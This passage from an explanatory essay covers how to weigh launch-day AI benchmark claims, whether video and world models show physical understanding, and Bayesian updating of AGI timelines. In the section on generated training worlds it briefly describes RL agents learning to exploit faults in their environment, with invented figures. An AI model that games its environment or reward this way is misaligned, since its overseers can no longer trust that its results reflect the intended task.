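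o3 was still a real improvement. It scores 147 in Epoch AI's table, against 143 for o1, which was fully released in December 2024. The gain was 4.4 points in four months, or about 13 a year, almost exactly in line with the trend. (Scores differ by a point or two in other versions of the index.) But it would have been a mistake to treat o3's December figure as the level users could expect from the product.

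Llama 4 was a worse case. When Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The version that ranked second was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the version developers could download came 32nd when the site tested it. Meta admitted using a different version, BusinessGhana reports, but denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the results had been "fudged", according to Forlini. Maverick's ECI of 133 was about 12 points below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a week earlier. With the frontier advancing 14 points a year, Maverick was about ten months behind.

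Few outsiders could use Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's claim that it was a leap in hacking ability was harder to check. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It couldn't establish how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice.

Exploiting flaws is easier to measure than finding them, because an attack either works or fails. A list of newly discovered flaws doesn't show how much code the model searched, how many false alarms people had to discard, or whether an older model with the same budget would have found the same flaws. So part of Anthropic's claim was confirmed and the rest was left open.

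Anthropic's own index doesn't show how large the overall advance is either. According to a profile of Epoch AI, Anthropic adapted the ECI by adding hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and too little data links the two scales to compare them directly. The 13-point gap between Fable 5.2's 179 on Anthropic's index and Astra's 166 on Epoch AI's therefore doesn't measure how much better Fable 5.2 is.

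### Why the scores differ

| Cause | Example | Difference in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena | 2nd place or 32nd |
| More attempts per task | Astra on a test of reverse-engineering software | 88.0% in one attempt, 99.2% within four |
| Limit on steps | Sol on recent browser flaws | 5.5% with a 300-turn limit, 11.5% with looser limits |
| Harness | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% |
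| Possible contamination | Astra on older and on recent software flaws | 100% and 39% |
| Access to the test | o3 on FrontierMath | Unknown |
| Grading | Correct but slow programs that a grader marks as failures | Usually a few points |

Extra attempts are the easiest cause to overlook, because a score within four attempts looks like any other percentage. Sol solved 55.9% of the reverse-engineering tasks on its first try and 68.7% within four. If each attempt had been an independent draw with a 55.9% chance of success, it would have solved 96% within four, but it mostly kept failing the same tasks. Outside a benchmark, extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded.

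When models score lower on a new test, it is hard to tell whether the old test was contaminated or the new one is harder. OpenAI worried that its models had seen the published software flaws in the benchmark ExploitBench, so it built a new test from 20 flaws from the previous three months. Scores fell sharply, but some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so contamination probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Astra's lead over Sol also looked bigger on the new test. Astra scored 100% on the old test and Sol scored 78.5%, while on the new one Astra's 39% was more than three times the better of Sol's two results.

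Launch scores can also change after publication. Forlini found from archived copies of the Astra post that the model's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations are noisy by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, harness and run. That explanation is reasonable for one-off differences, but if a company reruns its tests and keeps the better results, its scores will be biased in its favor. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, which people outside OpenAI need to judge whether a two-point change is noise.

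### When outside testers measure too little

An independent score can be too low because outsiders know less about a model and have less money to spend on testing it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 before the company examined the standard harness. Results over the next few months showed that this score greatly understated what the model could learn. OpenAI says it has found other public benchmarks where a generic harness discarded the model's reasoning. METR's test of an early GPT-4.5 had a milder form of this problem because the harness was tuned for a different model.

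Testing budgets can also affect scores. ARC Prize had a testing limit of $10,000 in June, and when Opus 4.8 exceeded it, the foundation announced a maximum cost per game. Astra's best run on the standard harness cost $26,000, and its runs at lower reasoning settings cost even more. A tester limited to $10,000 would have had to stop any of these runs early.

Some grading errors also lower models' scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading in August, scores rose slightly with no change to the models. In September it fixed errors in an answer key and stopped marking slow but correct programs as wrong.

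A company with a bad score has an incentive to blame the test. Its complaint is more convincing if the change it wants is available to ordinary customers, helps on other tasks and doesn't draw on knowledge of the test. OpenAI's memory settings do well by this standard, since any developer can turn them on and they contain nothing specific to ARC-AGI-3. A prompt that OpenAI added on one coding benchmark, with instructions for Astra to avoid excessive test files and unnecessary complexity, is more doubtful. The instructions resemble those in OpenAI's own coding product but could also suit the graders. The fair remedy is to give every model equivalent help. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, clearly labelled.

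Which score to use depends on the question. The result with good memory is more relevant to what people can build with Astra today. Any harness will do for measuring how much better Astra is than Sol, as long as both models use the same one.

### How large is the usual gap?

Nobody appears to have published the average gap between launch scores and later independent ones across many releases. The well-known cases can't be used to estimate it, because people tend to write about large gaps. A proper study would pair each launch score with an independent score for the same model version, benchmark version and effort level, and would include the releases with little or no gap.

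Two benchmarks in OpenAI's table from the Astra launch also appear in Artificial Analysis' tests from the following week, which allows a small comparison between launch-day and independent scores.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0: OpenAI's table | Terminal-Bench 4.0: Artificial Analysis | AutomationBench: OpenAI's table | AutomationBench: Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% | 41.4% | 41.6% |
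| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% | 18.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% | 31.4% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% | 26.9% | 28.3% |

The AutomationBench figures are the share of workflows that a model completes in full. Across the seven pairs, the two sources differ by an average of 1.9 points, and the differences almost cancel out. OpenAI's table understated Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which was 2.1 points in OpenAI's figures and 7.1 points in the independent ones. OpenAI may have copied some of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards, and seven pairs from one launch are far too few for a general rule. But they suggest that ordinary rows in a launch table can be accurate even when the headline number is misleading.

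### What to do with a launch-day score

It helps to save a copy of the announcement on launch day, since the numbers may change. A useful record of each important score includes the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the harness and the benchmark version. It also includes whether the older models and rivals had the same setup, which the footnotes may show. With Astra, the first footnote already disclosed that OpenAI had used its own harness. If the company doesn't give these details, the record should note that they are missing.

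| Time after release | Results to wait for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The same day to one week | The benchmark owner's own test; independent leaderboards | ARC Prize on Astra; Epoch AI on o3; Chatbot Arena on Llama 4 |
| A few weeks | Broad indices and time horizons | The ECI; METR's measurements |
| Two months or more | Tests of restricted models; trials on real work | Epoch AI's review of Mythos |

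The waiting period for independent tests should start when outsiders can use the model. o3 was announced four months before its release, and waiting during those months would not have shown how the product performed.

Until outside results arrive, an ordinary score on an established benchmark deserves nearly full weight, give or take about 4 points. A record that depends on a new harness or unusual amounts of compute deserves less. On the standard harness, Astra kept about 60% of its headline gain over Sol. The released o3 kept about a third of its announced gain on FrontierMath (8 of 23 points), and Llama 4 kept almost none of its ranking. Counting half of the gain from this kind of record is a sensible provisional rule, but it is based on a few notorious cases and is probably too harsh for most launches.

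A working exploit or a computer-checked proof is good evidence that someone achieved the result with the model, no matter who announces it. A claim about a model with restricted access should count for very little until an outsider has tested it, unless the claim comes with output that others can check.

Once independent scores are available, a fair comparison of the new model with its predecessor uses the same benchmark version and harness, and the result may raise or lower the estimate. The version matters because index scores keep changing. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now gives the model a score of 57, after 61 on launch day and 53 six days later.

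## Video generators and world models as evidence

Companies usually launch video models with their best clips, which outsiders can't rerun as they would a benchmark. Some also make large claims about these models. In 2024 OpenAI presented its video generator, Sora, as a foundation for models that can simulate the real world, a capability it called "an important milestone for achieving AGI". Google DeepMind says much the same about Genie 3, which generates worlds that users can explore.

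### How the two kinds of model work

A video generator turns a text prompt, sometimes with a starting image, into a clip. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) copied Sora's design for its experiments. In that design, one network compresses video into a much smaller set of numbers, divided into patches that each cover part of the picture for a short time. During training, a program adds random noise to the patches of real clips, and a second network learns to remove it. To make a new clip, the second network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt. It works on all the frames together, so nobody can change the course of events halfway through.

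An interactive world model generates a frame or a few frames, takes a command from a user or an AI agent, and then generates what comes next. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WMEval*, describe this as sampling from a probability distribution:

next frame ~ p(next frame | all frames so far, all actions so far)

TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) compares the model's frame-by-frame generation to the way a language model writes one token after another. Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds for each. Every frame becomes input for later ones, so small errors can build up.

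A conventional game engine stores the position and speed of every object and draws the picture from that record. A world model like Genie 3 has no record that a tester can read. When a user turns away from a house and back again, the house will look the same only if the network recovers its appearance from earlier frames. An interactive model therefore has to do more than a clip generator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists faithful responses to actions, a persistent state and a limited response time as requirements.

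### The claim and LeCun's objection

The case for these models as steps toward general intelligence resembles the case for language models. To predict how a video continues, a model has to capture how things fall, collide and flow. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text to video generator*, OpenAI admitted in 2024 that Sora got breaking glass wrong and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, but it expected larger models to fix this. A year later, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) called the first Sora "the GPT‑1 moment for video". Google DeepMind's argument is more about agents. According to the abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Genie 3*, agents could train in an unlimited range of generated worlds.

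One objection is that a model trained on recorded video never intervenes in anything, whereas a child who pushes a toy finds out what the push causes. The model may therefore confuse cause with correlation. It could also produce convincing clips just by recombining common patterns.

Yann LeCun has a different objection. He agrees that video is a good source of knowledge about the world, as *A Survey* (2025) recounts, but thinks models should predict abstract states instead of pixels. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a model that has to draw every leaf spends much of its capacity on detail that doesn't matter. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In its video version, V-JEPA, a program hides part of a video, and training minimises

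loss = | P(E(x)) − E′(y) |

Here x is the visible part and y the hidden part. The encoders E and E′ turn them into lists of numbers, and P predicts the second list from the first. An encoder can lower the loss by leaving out whatever can't be predicted, such as the leaves. It could also make the loss zero without learning anything, by giving the same output for every video. To prevent this, the developers make E′ a slowly updated copy of E and don't train it directly.

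A JEPA model doesn't produce video, so people have to judge it by what it helps a robot or another program do, which is a better test than how impressive a video looks.

### Does realistic video imply a model of the world?

Kang and colleagues tested this with physical laws they chose themselves. They trained models from scratch on up to 3 million simple videos of balls that rolled, collided or fell. When a rolling ball's speed and size were within the training range, the best model's average velocity error was 0.012, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large, and neither more data nor a bigger model reliably reduced it.

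The models seemed to copy the nearest training case. After training only on fast balls, they tended to speed up slow ones. In all 1,400 tests, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares. When matching a training case, the models gave most weight to colour, then size, velocity and shape.

Scaling did help with new combinations of familiar things. In another experiment, each video contained four of eight types of object. When Kang and colleagues trained a model on 6 of the 70 possible combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of unseen combinations physically implausible. With 60 combinations in training, that fell to 10%. These were tiny models trained on a simulated two-dimensional world, so the results don't show the limits of today's systems. But they suggest that a model trained on very varied video could handle most everyday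 scenes without learning the underlying physical laws, and then fail when speeds or forces are unusual.

Larger commercial models had similar trouble with real footage. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck blocking the middle. They gave eight models the start of each video and had them generate the next five seconds. They then compared where, when and how much things moved with the real recording, on a scale where two recordings of the same experiment score 100. The best model scored 29.5.

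Sora scored only 10.0, the lowest of the eight, although its clips looked the most real. An AI judge asked to pick the fake from a pair of videos was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing. Sora scored low partly because it often cut to a new camera angle, which the test penalised. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but Sora's result shows that a clip can look real and still get the physics wrong.

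### Physics, memory and control in 2026

Hu and colleagues, from UC San Diego and the game-engine company Unity, ran the same actions in Unity's simulator and in six interactive models. In one scene, a ball rolls into a row of objects and should set off a chain of falls. An AI judge found the complete chain in 13 of 15 runs of the simulator but in only 3 of 15 runs of Project Genie, the public version of Genie 3. Using Project Genie's footage, the judge answered 90% of questions about single stages correctly. If each of the four stages had been right 90% of the time independently, about ten runs would have kept the whole chain, so the questions about single stages probably missed many faults.

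In a billiards scene, Project Genie's momentum and energy were off by about 27%, compared with 5% when the researchers applied the same measurement to Unity's own video. In another scene, the shadows of different objects implied sun positions 66 degrees apart. Unity sells the kind of simulator that world models might replace, so it has an interest in these results. Most measurements also used only five runs.

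*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tests longer sessions of 10 to 60 seconds. To measure memory, it has a model move through a scene and back, then compares 3D reconstructions from each half of the trip to find things that disappeared and things the model added. None of the more than ten models tested did reliably well on action, visual quality, physics and memory together, and memory got worse fastest as sessions grew longer.

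In first-person view, Genie 3 came first in physics and memory but eighth in following actions and ninth in visual quality, so picture quality was a poor guide to physics here too. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes a competing model, but bias toward that model would hardly explain Genie 3's two first places. Genie 3 is also awkward to test because it has no public API, so a person has to press the keys and record the screen (*WBench*, 2026).

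These tests differ too much to show how fast the models are improving. They do show that in 2026, as in 2024, a model that generates realistic video doesn't necessarily have a world model. The models have learned many regularities in how things behave, but *World Models* (2026) points out that nothing in them enforces physical laws.

### Does the knowledge carry over to reasoning and action?

The best evidence that it does comes from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Google DeepMind gave the company's video generator Veo 3 an image and an instruction for tasks it had not been trained on, and analysed 18,384 videos. In one task, the model had to animate a red circle sliding through a maze to a green circle, and a program checked whether the red circle crossed a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts,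 compared with 14% for Veo 2, which was announced about half a year earlier.

That is a big improvement, but allowing ten attempts makes both models look more reliable than they are. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, a 78% success rate within ten attempts would correspond to a 14% success rate per attempt, and Veo 2's to about 1.5%.

Veo 3 also scored below chance on visual analogies that involved rotating or reflecting a shape. Rewording the prompt changed its score on one symmetry task by 64 percentage points. A language model rewrites the prompts before they reach Veo, and it probably solved some tasks itself, such as the Sudokus. To check, Wiedemer and colleagues gave several key tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro as images, and it could not reliably solve them alone, so some of the reasoning seems to come from the video model. But when they wrote the small mazes out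 as text, Gemini did better than Veo 3.

The clearest result on action comes from V-JEPA 2, a JEPA model. It learned from over a million hours of video, then learned the effects of a robot arm's movements from less than 62 hours of robot footage. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, considers many possible sequences of movements, and predicts the abstract state that each would lead to. The robot makes the first move of the sequence whose predicted state is closest to the goal, then replans from a new camera image.

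*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports tests on robot arms in two laboratories, with no extra training for either. The arms reached a target position every time. They grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and they picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Oddly, grasping alone succeeded less often than picking and placing, which includes grasping, possibly because of the setup or the number of trials. For picking and placing, people gave the system three goal pictures in turn, so it did not have to work out the stages itself.

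So knowledge from video transfers, at least to short visual puzzles and simple arm movements. Neither experiment shows that it transfers to long tasks or to work that has little to do with vision.

### Would that shorten the path to transformative AI?

How much progress in video generation matters for timelines depends on the milestone. Language models already do part of the work of AI research without generating any video. GPT-6 Astra's symbolic notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games were a kind of world model that needed no pixels. Automating most paid work, by contrast, includes automating cooking, nursing and repairs. METR's coffee-making result suggests that AI is still poor at such tasks, so better physical prediction could matter a great deal there.

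OpenAI's priorities in 2026 fit this distinction. It decided in March to close Sora, which became unavailable on 26 April. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sora used too much compute, while *오픈AI 소라 문 닫았다* (송, 2026) cites high running costs and trouble keeping users. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, OpenAI dropped both the model and the app along with other "side projects" that used many servers, while xAI and Google continued with video. OpenAI now plans to bring Sora back, according to that article's headline.

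The closure is weak evidence about whether video models can learn physics. It suggests that OpenAI did not consider video generation essential to its next few models, even though it had called simulation a milestone on the way to AGI. As with GPT-4.5, a company short of chips may drop a worthwhile project because another one earns more.

Google has opened Genie 3, previously limited to trusted testers, to adult US subscribers of its AI Ultra plan through an experimental prototype called *Project Genie*. Competitors are also appearing. *Hy-Nomas* (2026) introduces a new interactive model and compares it with Genie 3 and two others on its own benchmark. More products and users are evidence of demand and investment, but not evidence that the models simulate physics more accurately.

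### Three ways a release could matter

**Direct ability.** The model might do valuable work itself, such as making films, analysing images or planning a robot's movements. Only robot planning matters much for the timelines discussed here, and so far it has been limited to movements that take a person seconds.

A generated world could serve as a training environment where an agent practises millions of tasks that nobody has programmed by hand. This could matter more than what the world model can do directly, because RL works best where a developer can produce many tasks cheaply. But agents trained with RL also learn to exploit faults in their environment. Suppose the right way to push an object succeeds 20% of the time in a generated world, and a wrong way that would always fail in reality succeeds 30% of the time (invented figures). Training would favour the wrong way, and more practice would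 strengthen the habit. A world that stays consistent for only a few minutes also can't teach an agent to manage a task that takes a day.

If more compute and data improve video models as steadily as they have improved language models, the method probably isn't specific to text. The jump from Veo 2 to Veo 3 is weak evidence for this, because Google has not published the training compute of either model, and better data or methods might explain the improvement. Kang and colleagues controlled the scale in their experiments and found that increasing it improved performance on new combinations of familiar elements, but not on cases outside the training range.

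Video might also ease the shortage of human text, but only if training on it improves abilities that matter outside video. Developers could test this by training two models on the same text, adding video for one, and comparing them on problems without pictures.

### Which results should change a timeline

| Result | What it would show | Effect on a timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, sharper clips that people can't tell from real footage | Better rendering | None |
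| A higher score on published physics scenes | Better physics, or training on similar scenes | Very little |
| Accurate predictions at speeds and forces outside the training range, improving with scale | The model has learned rules that extend beyond its examples | Somewhat earlier for physical work |
| Complete causal chains about as often as in a simulator, and stable memory for an hour | Generated worlds may be good enough to train agents | Slightly earlier, until someone trains the agents |
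| Agents trained mostly in generated worlds that beat those from conventional simulators on real robots, at equal cost | Practice in generated worlds carries over to reality | Clearly earlier for physical work |
| Better scores on problems without pictures after adding video to training | Video can make up for some of the missing text | Earlier for most milestones, including automated research |

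A forecaster should look for tests that put a model in unfamiliar conditions and measure the outcome. For example, a tester could ask a model to continue a video of a ball rolling on the Moon, then compare the ball's path with the one physics predicts. For a world model meant to train agents, the equivalent test is whether an agent trained in it can do the same task with a real robot in a room it has never seen.

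## How far one release should move a forecast

A forecaster can better judge how far a release should move a timeline by asking how much more probable it was under one view of AI progress than under another. People tend to go by how impressive the release is instead. If someone who expects a slowdown and someone who expects an acceleration both predicted what a new model can do, its release gives neither a reason to change their mind.

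In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) reviewed the evidence from the first half of the year. Time horizons had kept doubling every four months, which Wiblin found impressive but had expected, so it did not change the forecast. The arrival of useful AI agents did change it, because they came about a year earlier than Wiblin might have guessed.

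### The likelihood rule

For two views, A and B, Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

odds after = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

The odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, and P(result | A) is the probability of the result if A is true. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 3 turns even odds into three to one, or a probability of 75%.

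Suppose three views imply that a capability index rises by 8, 15 or 29 points a year. These are roughly the frontier's pace before reasoning models, its pace since then, and Anthropic's recent pace on its own index. A forecaster gives them prior probabilities (the ones held before the release) of 25%, 50% and 25%. Half a year after the last model, a new one scores 10 points higher. Single gains scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 4 points, because of measurement error and luck in development. If that noise follows a normal distribution, each view's likelihood is proportional to

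exp(−(10 − g)² / (2 × 4²))

where g is the gain that the view predicts for half a year.

| Points a year | Prior | Predicted gain, g | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 4 | 0.325 | 0.081 | 13% |
| 15 | 50% | 7.5 | 0.823 | 0.411 | 66% |
| 29 | 25% | 14.5 | 0.531 | 0.133 | 21% |

The three products add up to 0.625, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior, the probability after the release.

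The new model gained a third more than the middle view predicted, but the fastest view still became less likely because it had predicted an even bigger gain. A release has to gain more than 11 points, halfway between the two views' predictions of 7.5 and 14.5, before it favours 29 points a year over 15. The forecaster's average estimate of the pace rises only from 16.8 to 17.1 points a year. The spread changes most, since both extremes become less likely.

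The result also depends heavily on how much single gains vary by chance. If they scattered by 8 points instead of 4, the same release would leave the three views at 21%, 54% and 24%, close to where they started. The noise figure should be larger for a launch-day claim that outsiders have not yet tested than for an independent score.

### How large is an ordinary miss?

Forecasters can estimate the noise from their own past errors. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people on their forecasts for the coming year. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with what happened.

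| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, and one person's forecast would usually miss by more. A 10-point surprise on a single benchmark after a year is therefore ordinary, and a forecaster who treats it as a shock is underestimating the usual error.

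The survey also tests how well a year of benchmark scores can distinguish between views about timelines. People who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. But the two groups were about equally accurate, so the year's scores gave little reason to prefer either group's timeline.

Forecasts about AI's effects on the world missed by more. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of the error, but Epoch AI thinks most of it came from growth that almost nobody expected. Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

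### Three releases instead of one

Suppose three companies with separate base models and methods each release a model half a year after its predecessor, and each model gains 10 points over the last. If their errors are independent, the forecaster multiplies the three likelihoods under each view, which here means cubing the likelihood of a single 10-point gain. The probability of the middle view then rises to 86%.

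The errors are often not independent. When several models share a base model, one lucky pretraining run raises all their scores. When competitors copy the same training method, they get the same one-time gain. If the errors of n releases have a correlation of ρ with one another, the releases are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three releases count as 1.5, and no number of them can count for more than two.

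| Evidence | 8 a year | 15 a year | 29 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One release | 13% | 66% | 21% |
| Three releases, correlation 0.5 | 9% | 72% | 19% |
| Three independent releases | 3% | 86% | 12% |

Other people's forecasts can share a source in the same way. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year. Someone who has already updated their forecast on METR's findings should not update again by the full amount for each expert who read the same document, because the experts are adding their judgement to a measurement that has already been counted.

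### Predictable moves and the passage of time

Forecasters shouldn't expect the next release to move their forecast in a particular direction on average. If they are sure it will shorten their timeline, they should shorten it now. Suppose someone gives fast progress a 30% chance and thinks the next release has a 60% chance of beating the trend, which would raise their estimate to 40%. A release that misses the trend must then lower the estimate to 15%, because 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%.

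It is reasonable to expect new data to make a forecast more certain. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should narrow its range for automated coding, the project replied that it should on average, but that the range could widen if progress looked slow, because the remaining probability would then spread over many later years.

The time between releases is also evidence. If the 10-point gain in the example had taken nine months instead of six, the three views would have predicted gains of 6, 11.25 and 21.75 points. The posteriors would be 24%, 75% and less than 1%, so three extra months would almost rule out the fastest view. Developers choose when to release, and a company that waits until its new model clearly beats the old one will announce an advance every time. The length of the wait is then better evidence than the size of the advance.

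Even a period with no news should change a forecast slightly. If someone gave a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 and the year ends without it, that 10% has to go to later years, and the median moves a little later. This small move was predictable, but it doesn't break the rule that expected changes should average to zero, because a 10% chance of a very large move in the other direction balanced it.

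### From the index to the milestone

A timeline depends on both the pace of an index and the score at which the milestone arrives, and the score is often more uncertain. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will automate programming when its time horizon reaches somewhere between one working month and ten working years, or about 167 to 20,000 hours. The two ends of that range are nearly seven doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, they give dates about 28 months apart. Measuring a new model's horizon wrongly by a factor of two moves the date by only four months.

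A new model's score does little to settle disagreements about what benchmarks mean, because people on both sides can predict the same score. Epoch AI observes that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code, so a high score doesn't show that AI can automate that research. Epoch AI also describes the interpretation of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

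### Greenblatt's two moves

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He did so even though AI had progressed faster that year than before, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024.

Greenblatt had thought it quite plausible that larger training runs and much more RL would bring a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was about two and a quarter. The year's results were therefore much less likely if progress was very fast than if it was fairly fast. In odds, Greenblatt's cut to the probability for the earlier date implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, and the cut for the later date implies one of about 0.8. The probability for the later date fell less partly because, as Greenblatt acknowledged, steady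 progress also made an early stall less likely.

A reader asked Greenblatt whether changing his forecast was an overreaction to a single model, GPT-5. OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model that matched its competitors, or one that would not alarm the public. Greenblatt replied on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that most of the change came from the year as a whole and that GPT-5 was just the occasion to write it up. If GPT-5 had been his main evidence, the objection would have been strong, because a company with either aim might release a modest model whether its research was going well or badly.

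Eight months later, Greenblatt moved back toward shorter timelines. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from 15% to about 26%, a likelihood ratio of two. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both done much better than Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt considered this "not that much of an update by itself", since some models will always be large jumps, but then Opus 4.6 beat even the raised expectations.

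Greenblatt also noted that recent models, run with software that coordinated many AI agents, had completed programming projects that would take a person months, as long as the agents could easily check their own work. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, and now estimated that they were around 20 times as long. But the models still had poor judgement, and it was improving more slowly than their other skills.

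Greenblatt avoided counting one effect twice. More useful AI speeds up research, which should bring later milestones closer, but the earlier forecast already assumed this would happen as AI improved. Only an effect larger or earlier than expected is a reason to change the forecast.

Both moves fit the rule, although together they brought the estimate back to where it had been at the start of 2025. Returning to an earlier estimate doesn't by itself show overreaction. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the squares of the changes in a probability p add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), which measures how uncertain the forecaster is. Greenblatt's two changes give 0.10² + 0.11² = 0.022, while p(1 − p) fell from 0.19 to 0.13 and then rose back to 0.19. The squared changes therefore exceeded the net fall in uncertainty, but by far too little to suggest a habit of overreacting. Greenblatt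 acknowledged that the numbers were shaky, and had moved toward longer timelines in the week before publishing just by thinking more.

### The AI Futures Project's updates

The AI Futures Project regularly publishes revisions to its forecasts, so outsiders can see what changed them. Its milestones include the automated coder, which is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would make the company's human researchers unnecessary too.

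| Date | Change | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | A better model of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid 2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
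| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In December, improvements to the model changed the forecasts more than new evidence did, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The likelihood rule doesn't cover such corrections, because it assumes that the forecaster has already worked out correctly what each view predicts. A mistake in those predictions can change a forecast more than a year of releases does.

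AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists several reasons for the April revision. METR had published its new task suite, three more models had stayed on the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. These reasons all rest on a series of models, which fits the rule well.

Another of Kokotajlo's reasons for moving his forecast is weaker. He reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the whole move. A model's usefulness is relevant to how long a horizon automation requires. But Opus 4.6 had already helped to shorten his estimate of the doubling time, and one unusually good model would move both estimates toward an earlier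 date. In a forum thread about *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader inferred that the forecasts were quite sensitive to how impressive new models seemed, and the reply confirmed it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview days after the April update. A forecast with a four-month doubling time already assumes a stream of much better models, so the announcement didn't automatically make the update obsolete. Wiblin estimated that Mythos brought six months of progress in three, but thought a much larger base model could explain the jump. He noted that Anthropic's next model seemed to return to the old pace, but warned that this rested on two data points two months apart. METR later had more models to compare and concluded that the pace had risen.

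Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that even after Mythos their timelines had become only slightly shorter, though they felt more confident in them. The update's new methods extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue it earns. The April thread had already listed both as evidence that could change the forecast, which is a good safeguard against choosing the evidence afterwards.

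The project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, provides another safeguard of this kind because it contains many dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Other ways of averaging the predictions gave 58% to 84% in February, so grading even a forecast written in advance leaves some room for judgement.

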